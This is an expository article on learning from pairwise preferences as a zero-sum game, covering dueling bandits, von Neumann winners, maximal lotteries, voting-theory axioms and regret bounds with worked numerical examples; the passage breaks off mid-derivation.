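# Learning from pairwise preferences as a zero-sum game: dueling bandits, regret and Nash equilibria

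## How pairwise comparisons become a two-player game

In learning from pairwise preferences, a computer program finds out what people want by having them compare two things at a time. A person sees two rankings of search results, or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. The program records the choice and repeats this with new pairs over many rounds, without ever receiving a score. The wins and losses fit into a square table. If its entries are chosen suitably, this is also the payoff table of a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Researchers can then apply theorems from game theory to learning preferences.

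### Why compare instead of score

The paper *Chatbot Arena* describes a public website that works this way. A user types a question, gets answers from two anonymous language models, votes for one, and only then learns which models wrote them. Asking for a mark out of ten would give the program more information than a vote does.

The argument against absolute scores came largely from research on search engines. Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009) argued in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* that people struggle to rate the taste of a food or the quality of a page of search results on an absolute scale, but can reliably say that A tastes better than B. Yue and Joachims (2009) made a similar point about clicks in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. Users tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant, so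 a raw click count is a poor measure of the page's quality. A fairer test merges two rankings into one list and checks which ranking's results users click on more.

On a working search engine for research papers, two paired tests reliably tracked the quality of the results at the sample sizes tested, while none of eight absolute measures, such as the number of clicks or how often users rephrased a query, did.

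That evidence comes from search clicks, however, and doesn't establish that comparisons always beat ratings. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) treats the question as still under debate. Ratings take less effort, so a system can collect far more of them, but many good items get the maximum mark, and ratings can't separate them. In the paper's example of climate coverage, anyone can rate a piece of denialism as harmful and an expert's account as reliable. Deciding which of two decent explainers to recommend is harder, but the answer is more informative.

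### Duels and the preference matrix

Suppose there are K options. An option can be a single chatbot answer or a whole system. For example, Yue and colleagues considered a company that installs a search engine with K built-in ranking methods and wants to find the one that suits its documents.

A *duel* is one comparison of two options, a and b, ending in a noisy report of which one won. Score it +1 if a wins and −1 if b wins. The expected score is P(a,b), and the K by K table of these numbers is the *preference matrix* P. If a wins with probability p, the expected score is p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1), which simplifies to

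P(a,b) = 2 × Pr(a beats b) − 1.

An even match therefore has the entry 0, a certain win has +1, and an option that wins 70% of the time has 0.4. Adding one to an entry and halving the result gives the probability. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses this form of the matrix. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) uses the probability itself, and Yue and colleagues subtract one half from it, which makes their entries half as large as the ones here.

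The noise can come from one person whose preferences vary or from a crowd that disagrees. Yue and Joachims interpret it as coming from a crowd, so Pr(a beats b) is the fraction of users who prefer a, and a duel means asking one user at random. The basic model also assumes that these probabilities stay fixed over time and that duels are independent of one another. Voters sometimes have no preference between two answers, and the chatbot site, later renamed LMArena, lets them declare a tie. Busa-Fekete and colleagues mention that ties can be handled by giving each side half a point, which on average is the same as tossing a coin for the winner.

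Here is a small example with three search rankings, A, B and C, and a population of users in three groups.

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Each of these users has consistent preferences, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A beats B with 65% of users (the 40% and the 25%), B beats C with 75% (the 40% and the 35%), and C beats A with 60% (the 35% and the 25%). This is Condorcet's voting paradox, known since at least the eighteenth century. Dudík and colleagues point to the same effect in populations of users as a reason not to assume that a single best option exists.

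Converting the three percentages gives the preference matrix. Each entry is the expected score of the row option against the column option.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| **B** | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **C** | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

Swapping the two options flips the sign of the entry. A beats B 65% of the time, so the entry for A against B is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30, and the entry for B against A is 2 × 0.35 − 1 = −0.30. In general, if a beats b with probability p, then P(b,a) = 2(1 − p) − 1 = −(2p − 1) = −P(a,b). A matrix like this, equal to the negative of its own transpose, is called *skew-symmetric*. Its diagonal entries are zero because P(a,a) must equal −P(a,a), which fits the fact that an option wins half the time against an identical copy.

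Because of skew-symmetry, the learner has only K(K − 1)/2 unknown numbers to estimate for K options, which is three for three options and 4,950 for a hundred. It gets *bandit feedback*, meaning that each duel reveals only a noisy result for the two options played. To estimate an entry, it has to repeat the duel and take the share of wins, and close matches take the longest. In the analysis by Yue and colleagues, halving the margin roughly quadruples the bound on the number of duels needed to declare a winner.

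### Two imaginary players

P records which options tend to beat which others. To turn it into a game, let one player pick a row and another pick a column, without seeing each other's choice. The row player receives the entry where the row and column meet, and the column player receives its negative. The game is *zero-sum* because the two payoffs add up to zero. Because P is skew-symmetric, swapping the row and column choices flips the sign of the entry, so neither role has an advantage.

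In the example, a player who always picks the same option is easy to beat. Always A loses to C, always C loses to B, and always B loses to A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The way out is to randomise. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over options, from which the player draws the option to play. If the row player uses the mixed strategy x and the column player uses y, the row player's expected payoff is

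xᵀPy = the sum, over all pairs (a, b), of x(a) × P(a,b) × y(b).

This number has the same meaning as a single entry of the matrix, so a payoff of 0.10 means the row player's draw wins 55% of the time.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every game of this kind has one. In the example, it has both players choosing A half the time, B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time. To check this, take each option in turn and work out how it does against that mixture:

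- A scores 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.
- B scores −0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.
- C scores 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.

Nothing does better than break even against the mixture, so an opponent has no reason to change.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A learner working from noisy duels will rarely find the exact equilibrium, so researchers usually measure how far off it is by the *duality gap*, the total the two players could gain if each switched to the best reply while the other's strategy stayed fixed. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games…* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap for any game of this kind. (Its matrix holds the row player's losses, so its signs are opposite to those here.) A short derivation gives a much simpler formula for preference matrices.

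Start with the row player, who currently earns xᵀPy. The best available switch earns the maximum of uᵀPy over all mixed strategies u, and the gain is the difference. The column player wants the payoff to be low, and could push it down from xᵀPy to the minimum of xᵀPv over all mixed strategies v. Add the two gains together and the current payoff xᵀPy cancels:

Gap(x, y) = (max over u of uᵀPy) − (min over v of xᵀPv).

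The expected score of option k against an opponent who plays y is (Py)ₖ. Since uᵀPy is a weighted average of these scores, it cannot exceed the largest one. The row player can reach that score by putting all the weight on an option that attains it, so the first maximum is maxₖ (Py)ₖ.

By the same reasoning the column player needs only a single option, so the minimum is minₖ (Pᵀx)ₖ. This is where skew-symmetry comes in. Since Pᵀ = −P, that minimum equals minₖ (−(Px)ₖ), which is −maxₖ (Px)ₖ. Subtracting a negative gives a plus sign:

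Gap(x, y) = maxₖ (Px)ₖ + maxₖ (Py)ₖ.

In words, find the option that does best against x, find the option that does best against y, and add their two scores.

Neither term can be negative. A player who copies the opponent's strategy x earns xᵀPx, which is zero because P is skew-symmetric, so the best reply to x earns at least zero. The gap is therefore zero only when no option beats either x or y on average. This test is the same for both players, so we can define the gap of a single strategy x as the gap when both players use it, which is 2 × maxₖ (Px)ₖ. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) uses the same identity to analyse fictitious play, a procedure from the 1950s in which each player repeatedly replies to the opponent's past choices.

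For the three search rankings the numbers come out as follows.

| Strategy of both players | Best reply | How often the reply wins | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 60% | 0.40 |
| Always B | A | 65% | 0.60 |
| Always C | B | 75% | 1.00 |
| One third each | B | 53.3% | 0.13 |
| A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | any option ties | 50% | 0 |

When the entries lie between −1 and 1, the gap is at most 2. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) explains that a gap of at most ε means neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategies while the other player's strategy stays the same. In the table, mixing the three rankings equally is not an equilibrium, but the best challenger wins only slightly more than half of its duels against this mixture.

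### What the game stands for, and where it came from

No one is actually competing in this game, because a single learner picks both options and the person who judges the duel is not a player. Hait and colleagues class dueling bandits among the games in which a central controller chooses every player's action. In a price war, by contrast, each company can only watch what its rival charges. The learner in a dueling bandit knows the "opponent's" action because it chose that action itself.

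The second player represents the objection that people might have preferred something other than what the learner offers. This imaginary opponent can put forward any alternative. If a strategy has zero gap, no alternative beats it on average over the people who judge and the learner's random draws, though it may still lose any particular duel.

The name "dueling bandits" comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines by playing them and seeing the payout after each pull. Yue and colleagues replaced the payout with a comparison of two arms, and Yue and Joachims did the same for a continuous range of options. Yue and colleagues assumed a total order, in which the options can be ranked from best to worst, and measured success by regret, a running total of how far the chosen options fell short of the best one. A standard model that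 fits this order is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every option has a score and the log-odds of one option beating another equal the difference between their scores. Yue and Joachims assumed a hidden value for each option. Under either assumption the circle of A, B and C cannot happen, so neither paper needed to treat the problem as a game.

Dudík and colleagues dropped the assumption in 2015. They required only that P be skew-symmetric with entries between −1 and 1, and they introduced the game to dueling bandits to define a learner's goal when no single option beats all the others. Voting theorists had proposed an equivalent lottery over candidates in the 1960s. Dudík and colleagues also let an option be a *policy*, a rule that picks an action based on the circumstances, such as which ranking to show for a given query. The entry for two policies is then their average result over the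 situations that arise. More recent work on language models uses much the same construction. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025), the preference matrix is also skew-symmetric, with entries half the size of those used here, and training aims to find a policy whose lowest chance of being preferred, across all rival policies, is as high as possible.

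## Proofs about which option or mixture counts as best

The goal that Dudík and colleagues set for a learner is called the *von Neumann winner*, a mixed strategy that beats or ties every option on average. In symbols, w is a von Neumann winner if

w(1) × P(1,b) + w(2) × P(2,b) + … + w(K) × P(K,b) ≥ 0 for every option b.

An option drawn from w then wins at least half of its duels against any b, and so against any mixture of options too.

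### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

The proof takes one famous theorem and adds a few lines of algebra. Suppose the row player has to announce a mixed strategy w, and the column player then picks the most damaging reply u. The most the row player can secure is the maximum over w of the minimum over u of wᵀPu. If the column player has to announce first instead, the payoff is the minimum over u of the maximum over w. Going first is never an advantage, so the row player might expect to do worse that way. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the order makes no difference as long as both players may randomise:

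max over w of (min over u of wᵀPu) = min over u of (max over w of wᵀPu) = v.

The number v is the *value* of the game, and skew-symmetry forces it to be zero. A single number equals its own transpose, so wᵀPu = uᵀPᵀw. Since Pᵀ = −P, this is −uᵀPw. Substitute it into the left-hand side and pull out the minus sign, which turns each maximum into a minimum and each minimum into a maximum:

v = max over w of (min over u of −uᵀPw) = −[min over w of (max over u of uᵀPw)].

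The expression in square brackets is the right-hand side of the minimax theorem with u and w exchanged, so it equals v. This gives v = −v, so v = 0.

Some strategy w attains the maximum, because the payoff varies continuously and the set of mixed strategies is closed and bounded. Against the worst reply, w scores zero, so it scores at least zero against each single option and is therefore a von Neumann winner. Conversely, any von Neumann winner guarantees a score of at least zero, and no strategy can guarantee more than zero, so the von Neumann winners are exactly the optimal strategies of the game.

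The proof holds regardless of where the numbers in P come from or whether they fit a ranking. It doesn't give a method for finding w, but if P is known, linear programming can find w efficiently.

A *Condorcet winner* is an option c that beats every other option. If one exists, the only von Neumann winner is the strategy that puts all its weight on c, so randomising is unnecessary. Every other option has a negative score against c, and c scores zero against itself, so any strategy that puts weight on another option has a negative average score against c.

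### A cycle worked out in full

In an example with three options, option 1 wins 60% of its duels against option 2 (a margin of 0.2), option 2 wins 80% against option 3 (a margin of 0.6), and option 3 wins 70% against option 1 (a margin of 0.4).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| **2** | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **3** | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

A player who has to commit to one option does best with option 2, whose worst result is −0.2. A mixture can do better. Look for weights w(1), w(2) and w(3) against which each option scores exactly zero:

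- Option 1: 0.2 × w(2) − 0.4 × w(3) = 0, so w(2) is twice w(3).
- Option 2: −0.2 × w(1) + 0.6 × w(3) = 0, so w(1) is three times w(3).
- Option 3: 0.4 × w(1) − 0.6 × w(2) = 0, which agrees with the other two equations.

The weights are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, and since they add up to one, the equilibrium is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6).

The strategy w is the only equilibrium strategy. Suppose y is also one, so that no option scores above zero against y. Every option scores zero against w, so yᵀPw = 0, and by skew-symmetry wᵀPy = 0. The three options' scores against y therefore average to zero under the weights of w. Because those weights are all positive and no score is above zero, all three scores must be zero, so y solves the same equations as w.

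By the same algebra, each option's weight in any cycle of three is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here those margins are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and dividing each by their sum, 1.2, gives the weights.

An option's share can fall when it does better in a duel, which its supporters could reasonably find hard to accept. Suppose option 1 improves and now beats option 2 by 0.4. The weights become 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, so option 1's share drops from 50% to about 43%, while the share of option 3, which beats option 1, rises. In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, Rivest and Shen acknowledge this failure of *monotonicity* in a voting system they built on the same equilibrium.

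### Whether a lottery is an acceptable decision

A more basic objection is that the answer is a lottery. Rivest and Shen quote the economist Roger Myerson, who argued, following the political scientist William Riker, that an outcome decided partly by a random device cannot purely express the voters' will. They reply that the opposite is true. When majority preferences form a cycle, any option chosen by a rule that doesn't use chance loses to another option that more voters prefer, but no rule can beat the equilibrium lottery on average.

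The reply is correct about averages, but the guarantee holds only before the draw. If the lottery above produces option 1, 70% of people would rather have had option 3. Every option in a cycle has this problem, so a fixed choice doesn't avoid it either. Rivest and Shen also describe a version without chance, which picks the option with the largest weight. It performed about as well as the lottery in 10,000 simulated elections, but it has no proof of optimality. In the example, it would always pick option 1, which loses to option 3.

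How much this matters depends on the use. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, concede that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial, but they think lotteries suit decisions that recur often, such as where colleagues have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. The weights can also be shares of a budget or of time, with no random draw. A search engine answering thousands of queries is close to that case. The lottery also tends to involve few options. When Dudík and colleagues sampled more than a million preference matrices from a collection of search rankers, no von Neumann winner put weight on more than five rankers.

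### Borda and Copeland winners

Some definitions of a winner can pick out a single option even in a cycle. The *Borda winner* has the best average result against an opponent drawn uniformly at random. The *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of other options. In the example, each option beats exactly one other, so Copeland's method gives a three-way tie. The Borda winner is option 2, whose row adds up to 0.4, while the other two rows each add up to −0.2. Option 2 has the best average because it beats option 3 by a large margin, but it loses to option 1 in 60% of duels.

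Borda's method can fail to select a Condorcet winner. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which three voters rank a above b above c, and two rank b above c above a. Option a is the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals by three votes to two, but b is the Borda winner because it beats c by five votes to none.

Borda still has some merit. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe it as favouring broad acceptability, so it tends to select a compromise and mark down polarising answers. Critics reply that it favours bland ones. Much of the disagreement is about what the chosen option will be compared with. The average result is the right measure if the comparison is with a typical alternative, while the equilibrium is meant for cases where someone may put forward whichever alternative does best against the choice.

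The methods can select entirely different options. Dudík and colleagues constructed a matrix of five options in which the fourth is both the Borda and the Copeland winner but has no weight in the equilibrium. An equal mixture of the first three options beats it in only about 52% of duels. Such conflicts were rare in their search data, where the von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9% of sampled matrices.

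### What happens when an option has copies

Borda and Copeland have another weakness, which is that adding copies of an option can change the rest of the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates this with a group choosing a restaurant. Someone wants to count the two floors of the Chinese restaurant as separate options. The floors are *clones*, meaning that, compared with any other restaurant, each person likes either both floors more or both floors less. A method satisfies *independence of clones* if adding clones does not change the rest of the outcome.

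Adding two exact copies of option 1 to the example makes three in all, without changing anyone's preferences. The three tie with one another and have the same results against options 2 and 3 as before.

| | Average win rate before | Average win rate after | Rivals beaten before | Rivals beaten after | Equilibrium weight before | Equilibrium weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | 46.7% | 48% for each copy | 1 | 1 for each copy | 1/2 | 1/2 in total |
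| **Option 2** | 56.7% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Option 3** | 46.7% | 56% | 1 | 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

(The averages count a duel of an option against itself as half a win.) The Borda winner changes from option 2 to option 3, because a random opponent is now more likely to be a copy of option 1, which option 3 usually beats. Option 3 also becomes the sole Copeland winner, because its victories over the three identical versions of option 1 are counted separately. In equilibrium, these versions together still get half the weight, because they all have the same win probabilities against any opponent. Adding their weights together turns any equilibrium of the larger game into an equilibrium of the original game, which has only one.

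Dudík and colleagues considered this crucial for their setting, because a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can easily crowd a public leaderboard of language models by releasing several minor variants of one model.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that a program can merge exact copies before learning begins, but that two answers from a language model are more likely to differ by a synonym or a turn of phrase. The equilibrium also offers some protection against these near-copies. Suppose a new option's results against every other option are within δ of an old option's. The old equilibrium strategy scores at least zero against the old option, so it scores at least −δ against the new one. No option therefore beats it by more than δ, although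 the exact equilibrium weights may change by much more than δ.

### When there is more than one equilibrium

With three copies of option 1, the half share can be split among them in any way, so the game has infinitely many equilibria. Exact ties between different options can have the same effect. In Rivest and Shen's simulated elections, with 100 voters and five candidates, the equilibrium was unique in about 77% of cases. When there are several equilibria, a rule for naming the best mixture needs a way to choose among them. Rivest and Shen choose the most evenly spread one, which has the smallest sum of squared weights.

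Ties of this kind are easily broken. If the number of voters is odd and each ranks all the options without ties, the equilibrium is unique. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) credit this theorem to Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton. All equilibria also have the same guarantee, so a learner can use any of them if the goal is only to be unbeatable.

A harder problem is that the weights can jump when preferences barely change. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with two groups of users and three models. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. Every margin is 0.6. If 49% of users are English speakers, the combined preferences form a cycle, and the rule for three options gives weights of about 49.5%, 1% and 49.5%. At 51%, model 1 is the Condorcet winner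 and gets all the weight, so a shift of two percentage points in the mix of users drops model 3 from about 49.5% to zero.

The quality of the strategy hardly changes, however. Against the lottery from the 49% population, the best challenger in the 51% population wins only 50.6% of duels. So the equilibrium is a dependable way to choose something that few alternatives can improve on, but its weights are a poor measure of how good each model is.

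### The special case where every option has a score

None of these complications arise if each option has a score that determines its duels. In the Bradley–Terry model, where the log-odds of winning equal the difference of the scores s, the preference matrix is

P(a,b) = 2 / (1 + e^(s(b) − s(a))) − 1.

This is positive exactly when a has the higher score. If one option has a higher score than every other option, it beats them all, so it is the Condorcet winner, the Copeland winner and the only option played in equilibrium. It also does better than any other option against each opponent, so it has the highest average and is the Borda winner too. The same reasoning applies to any model in which the chance of winning increases with the difference in scores.

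People often fit this model to data without knowing whether such scores exist. Halpern and colleagues show that the fitted scores then put the options in Borda order, provided that data are unlimited, each option has its own score, and both options in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. The result has roots in the work of Ernst Zermelo. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the observed results as likely as possible. Raising an option's score improves the fit if the option wins more often on average than the model predicts, and lowering it improves the fit if the option wins less often. At the best fit, therefore, every option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the options by their actual average win rates, which is the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues add that the scores give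 Copeland's order instead if someone first replaces each pair's results with the majority verdict.

With uniform draws, the fit to the three-option cycle gives equal scores to options 1 and 3, which have equal Borda averages. Option 2's score is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

| Duel | Actual win rate | Win rate in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 against option 2 | 60% | 40% |
| Option 2 against option 3 | 80% | 60% |
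| Option 3 against option 1 | 70% | 50% |

The fit matches all three averages but gets all three duels wrong, even reversing the result between options 1 and 2. Three scores have only two independent differences, so they cannot represent three unrelated margins, and the fit loses the cycle.

The ranking can also depend on how often each pair meets. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) considers a game like rock-paper-scissors, which has no true ranking. It reports that if one pairing occurs more often than the other two, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks one member of that pair first.

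Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, fits scores to people's comparisons and then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, this amounts to choosing the Borda winner, whereas training towards a Nash equilibrium amounts to choosing by a lottery already known in voting theory.

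### The same mixture in voting theory

That lottery is the *maximal lottery*. Germain Kreweras described a version in 1965, and Fishburn developed the idea independently in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984). It is a von Neumann winner of P when the entries of P come from votes instead of duels. Fishburn showed that it never selects an option if there is another option that every voter prefers.

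The early versions did not all treat the margins in the same way. According to Brandl and colleagues, Kreweras kept only the sign of each margin, while Fishburn allowed a whole family of transformations, including cubes. The choice changes the resulting mixture in the running example, where signs alone give each option one third and cubed margins give 75%, 22% and 3%.

Brandl and colleagues found a reason to prefer the plain margins. They looked for voting rules with two properties:

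- *Population-consistency*: if two separate groups of voters would each choose a certain lottery, the combined group chooses it too.
- *Composition-consistency*: adding variants of an option leaves the probabilities of all other options unchanged, and the variants share their probability in the proportions the rule would choose if they were the only options.

"Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice" proves that no rule that selects options without assigning them probabilities satisfies both population-consistency, which concerns merging groups of voters, and composition-consistency, which concerns groups of similar options. Among rules that return lotteries, only the rule that returns all maximal lotteries satisfies both.

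Maximal lotteries are population-consistent because the combined group's matrix is a weighted average of the two groups' matrices, so a lottery that scores at least zero against every option in both also does so in the combination. This argument does not work if the margins are cubed, and with four or more options the resulting rule can violate population-consistency. Proving that no other rule qualifies is much harder.

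The theorem applies to rules that treat all voters alike and depend only on the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. The rule must respond continuously to changes in those fractions and seldom return more than one lottery. If it returns two lotteries, it must also return every mixture of them. With one voter and two options, it must choose the one the voter prefers. The theorem also requires an infinite supply of possible options, although each vote involves only finitely many. Brandl and Brandt later proved a version for finite numbers of voters with a weaker continuity condition. That version needs the infinite supply, because for any finite supply of at least five options they found another rule that passes both tests and sometimes returns lotteries that are not maximal.

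Independence of clones can replace composition-consistency if the rule must also elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. This alternative set of axioms makes it clearer what a critic has to give up. Borda's method is population-consistent, but it is not independent of clones and can pass over a Condorcet winner. *Random dictatorship*, which picks a voter at random and takes that voter's favourite, is population-consistent and independent of clones but can also pass over a Condorcet winner.

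The uniqueness proof assumes that each voter ranks the options consistently, but preference data may not meet this assumption. The data in the three-option example can't, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "1 beats 2", "2 beats 3" and "3 beats 1". With consistent voters, the three percentages could total at most 200, but they total 210, so some of the answers must be noisy or circular. Maximal lotteries still exist for such data and, as Brandl and colleagues note, still have both properties, but the theorem no longer shows that they are the only method that does.

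### Margins are not strengths of feeling

The entries of P measure how many people prefer one option to another, or how often it wins, but not how much anyone cares. If 51% of users slightly prefer A and 49% find it intolerable, A beats B by 0.02 and the equilibrium is to choose A every time. No method that uses only P can distinguish this case from one where everyone is nearly indifferent. A separate set of proofs addresses how much average welfare can be lost as a result.

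Brandt defends using comparisons alone, arguing that preference strengths are hard to obtain. People often don't know their complete preferences over lotteries, and any numbers they assign to options tend to be arbitrary. He also compares majority rule with a proportional lottery, which gives each of two options a chance equal to its share of the votes. With two voters for a and one for b, majority rule satisfies two thirds of the voters. The proportional lottery satisfies each a-voter with probability 2/3 and the b-voter with probability 1/3, an average of 5/9.

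That calculation counts every satisfied voter equally, which is the point in dispute. Brandt grants that the proportional lottery protects against a "tyranny of the majority" by giving the minority some chance of getting its way. But the lottery will sometimes select an option that most people oppose.

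## Proved bounds on regret in repeated duels

So far we have assumed that the table P is known. In practice, a learner starts without it and has to run duels to find out which options are good. While it searches, people get poor rankings and answers. *Regret* is the total loss from these poor results, and most theorems about dueling bandits bound how fast it grows.

### What a round costs

Let i(t) and j(t) be the two options that the learner plays in round t. Its regret after T rounds is

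R(T) = max over k of the sum, over rounds t = 1 to T, of [P(k, i(t)) + P(k, j(t))] / 2.

For each option k, the sum adds up the average score k would have had against the two options in each duel. Regret is the largest of these sums, the one for the option that would have done best. This definition comes from Dudík and colleagues and doesn't need a Condorcet winner. A regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds means the best option would have averaged 0.01 against the options played, a win rate of 50.5%.

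In one preference cycle, option 1 beats option 2 by 0.2, option 2 beats option 3 by 0.6 and option 3 beats option 1 by 0.4. If the learner plays option 1 against option 2 in every round, option 1 averages (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1 against that pair, while options 2 and 3 both average −0.1. Regret therefore grows by 0.1 per round.

Regret can't be negative. If we draw two options at random from the 2T that the learner played, the first has an expected score of zero against the second, by skew-symmetry. So at least one of the options played must average zero or better against all of them.

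When there is a Condorcet winner c, the margin P(c,i) measures how far option i falls short of it. Each round, *strong regret* adds the average of the two options' shortfalls, so a round adds nothing only if c plays itself. *Weak regret* adds the smaller shortfall, so any duel that includes c adds nothing. Weak regret would suit a chatbot that shows two answers side by side, if the user needs only one good answer. R(T) is always at least as large as the strong regret, because the maximum in R(T) is taken over options that include c.

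Papers define these names differently. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use "strong regret" for the larger shortfall, and their margins are half the size of those here. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, mostly count one full unit of regret for every round that has any, however small the shortfall.

### Regret as the players' regrets

Each of the two imaginary players also has a regret of its own, which compares its payoffs with what a fixed option would have earned against the same opponent. In one round, the row player's shortfall against option k is P(k, j) − P(i, j). The column player's payoff is −P(i, j), which equals P(j, i), so its shortfall is P(k, i) − P(j, i). Add the two and the payoffs cancel:

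P(k, j) − P(i, j) + P(k, i) − P(j, i) = P(k, i) + P(k, j).

The learner's regret for the round is half of this, so for any fixed k the learner's regret is exactly half the sum of the players' regrets.

When each player's regret is measured against that player's own best k, the relation becomes an inequality. In the example where the learner always plays option 1 against option 2, the row player has no regret, since option 1 is the best reply to option 2. The column player loses 0.2 per round and could have won 0.4 with option 3, a regret of 0.6. Half the sum is 0.3, but the learner's regret is 0.1, because no single option is the best reply to both. R(T) is therefore at most half the sum of the players' regrets, which is enough for an upper bound. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025) count the whole sum as strong regret in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games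 with Bandit Feedback*, but the factor of one half applies throughout here.

Theorists usually state regret bounds as orders of growth, without constants. The orders that matter for duels differ greatly over long runs.

| Rounds T | ln T | √T | T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 464 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 18 | 10,000 | 215,443 |

All three grow more slowly than T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

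### Sparring

The inequality suggests a way to build a learner from two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, which is designed for numerical rewards. In each round, one copy picks the row and the other picks the column. A person judges the duel, and the copy that picked the winner receives +1 while the other receives −1. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims proposed this method in 2014 under the name *sparring*, but Dudík and colleagues note that they gave no details.

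The copies can run without any information that they are in a game, but the game makes their task harder. Unlike a slot machine's average payout, an option's average payoff here changes as the other copy's strategy changes. UCB1, a standard algorithm for fixed average payouts, can have regret proportional to T in this setting. Sparring therefore calls for an algorithm whose guarantee holds for any sequence of payoffs, including one that an adversary picks. The best such algorithms have regret of order √(KT) for K options. If both copies have this guarantee, half the sum of their regrets is also of order √(KT), and so is the learner's regret, for every preference matrix, with or without cycles.

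No learner can keep regret below order √T on every preference matrix, even if there is always a Condorcet winner. Detecting a margin of Δ takes roughly 1/Δ² duels, so a margin of 1/√T takes about T duels to detect. The learner therefore chooses badly in a sizeable share of the T rounds. Each of those rounds adds about 1/√T to the regret, which makes the total of order √T.

### One round of Tsallis-INF

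Ito and colleagues let both players run *Tsallis-INF*, a bandit algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin. Each copy keeps a running total L(i) of estimated losses for every option i, where a loss is the negative of a score. In round t it chooses the mixed strategy x that minimises

the sum over i of L(i) × x(i), minus 4√t × the sum over i of √x(i).

The first sum is small when x favours options with low losses. Subtracting the square roots rewards spreading the weight, and since a square root rises steeply near zero, every option keeps some probability. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

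x(i) = 4t / (L(i) + λ)²,

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The copy then draws an option, plays it and receives r, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It adds (1 − r)/x(i) − 1 to the total of the option it played and −1 to the totals of all the others. Dividing by x(i) corrects for how rarely the copy plays an option, so the estimates are right on average. For example, a result for an option with a 10% chance of being drawn counts ten times.

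Suppose there are three options. In round 1 all totals are zero and both copies give each option a probability of one third. The row copy draws option 1, the column copy draws option 2, and option 1 wins.

- The row copy adds (1 − 1)/(1/3) − 1 = −1 to option 1 and −1 to the other two. The totals are still equal, so it stays at one third each.
- The column copy adds (1 + 1)/(1/3) − 1 = 5 to option 2 and −1 to the other two. With t = 2, the probabilities add up to one when λ is about 5.16, which gives options 1 and 3 about 46% each and option 2 about 8%.

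One lost duel has cut option 2 from 33% to 8%. A win never changes the differences between the totals, so with this estimator a copy learns only from its losses. Later moves are smaller because the growing factor √t gives more importance to spreading the weight, so a single result counts for less.

### Logarithmic regret with a Condorcet winner

Tsallis-INF has a √(KT) regret guarantee against any opponent, so sparring with it achieves the general bound. When there is a Condorcet winner c, Ito and colleagues prove a much lower bound with a *self-bounding* argument, which is short enough to give here for preference matrices.

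Write Δ(i) for the margin P(c,i), and let x(t,i) and y(t,i) be the probabilities that the two copies give option i in round t. Let S be the sum of the copies' expected regrets against c. By the identity for the players' regrets,

S = the sum, over all rounds t and all options i other than c, of Δ(i) × [x(t,i) + y(t,i)].

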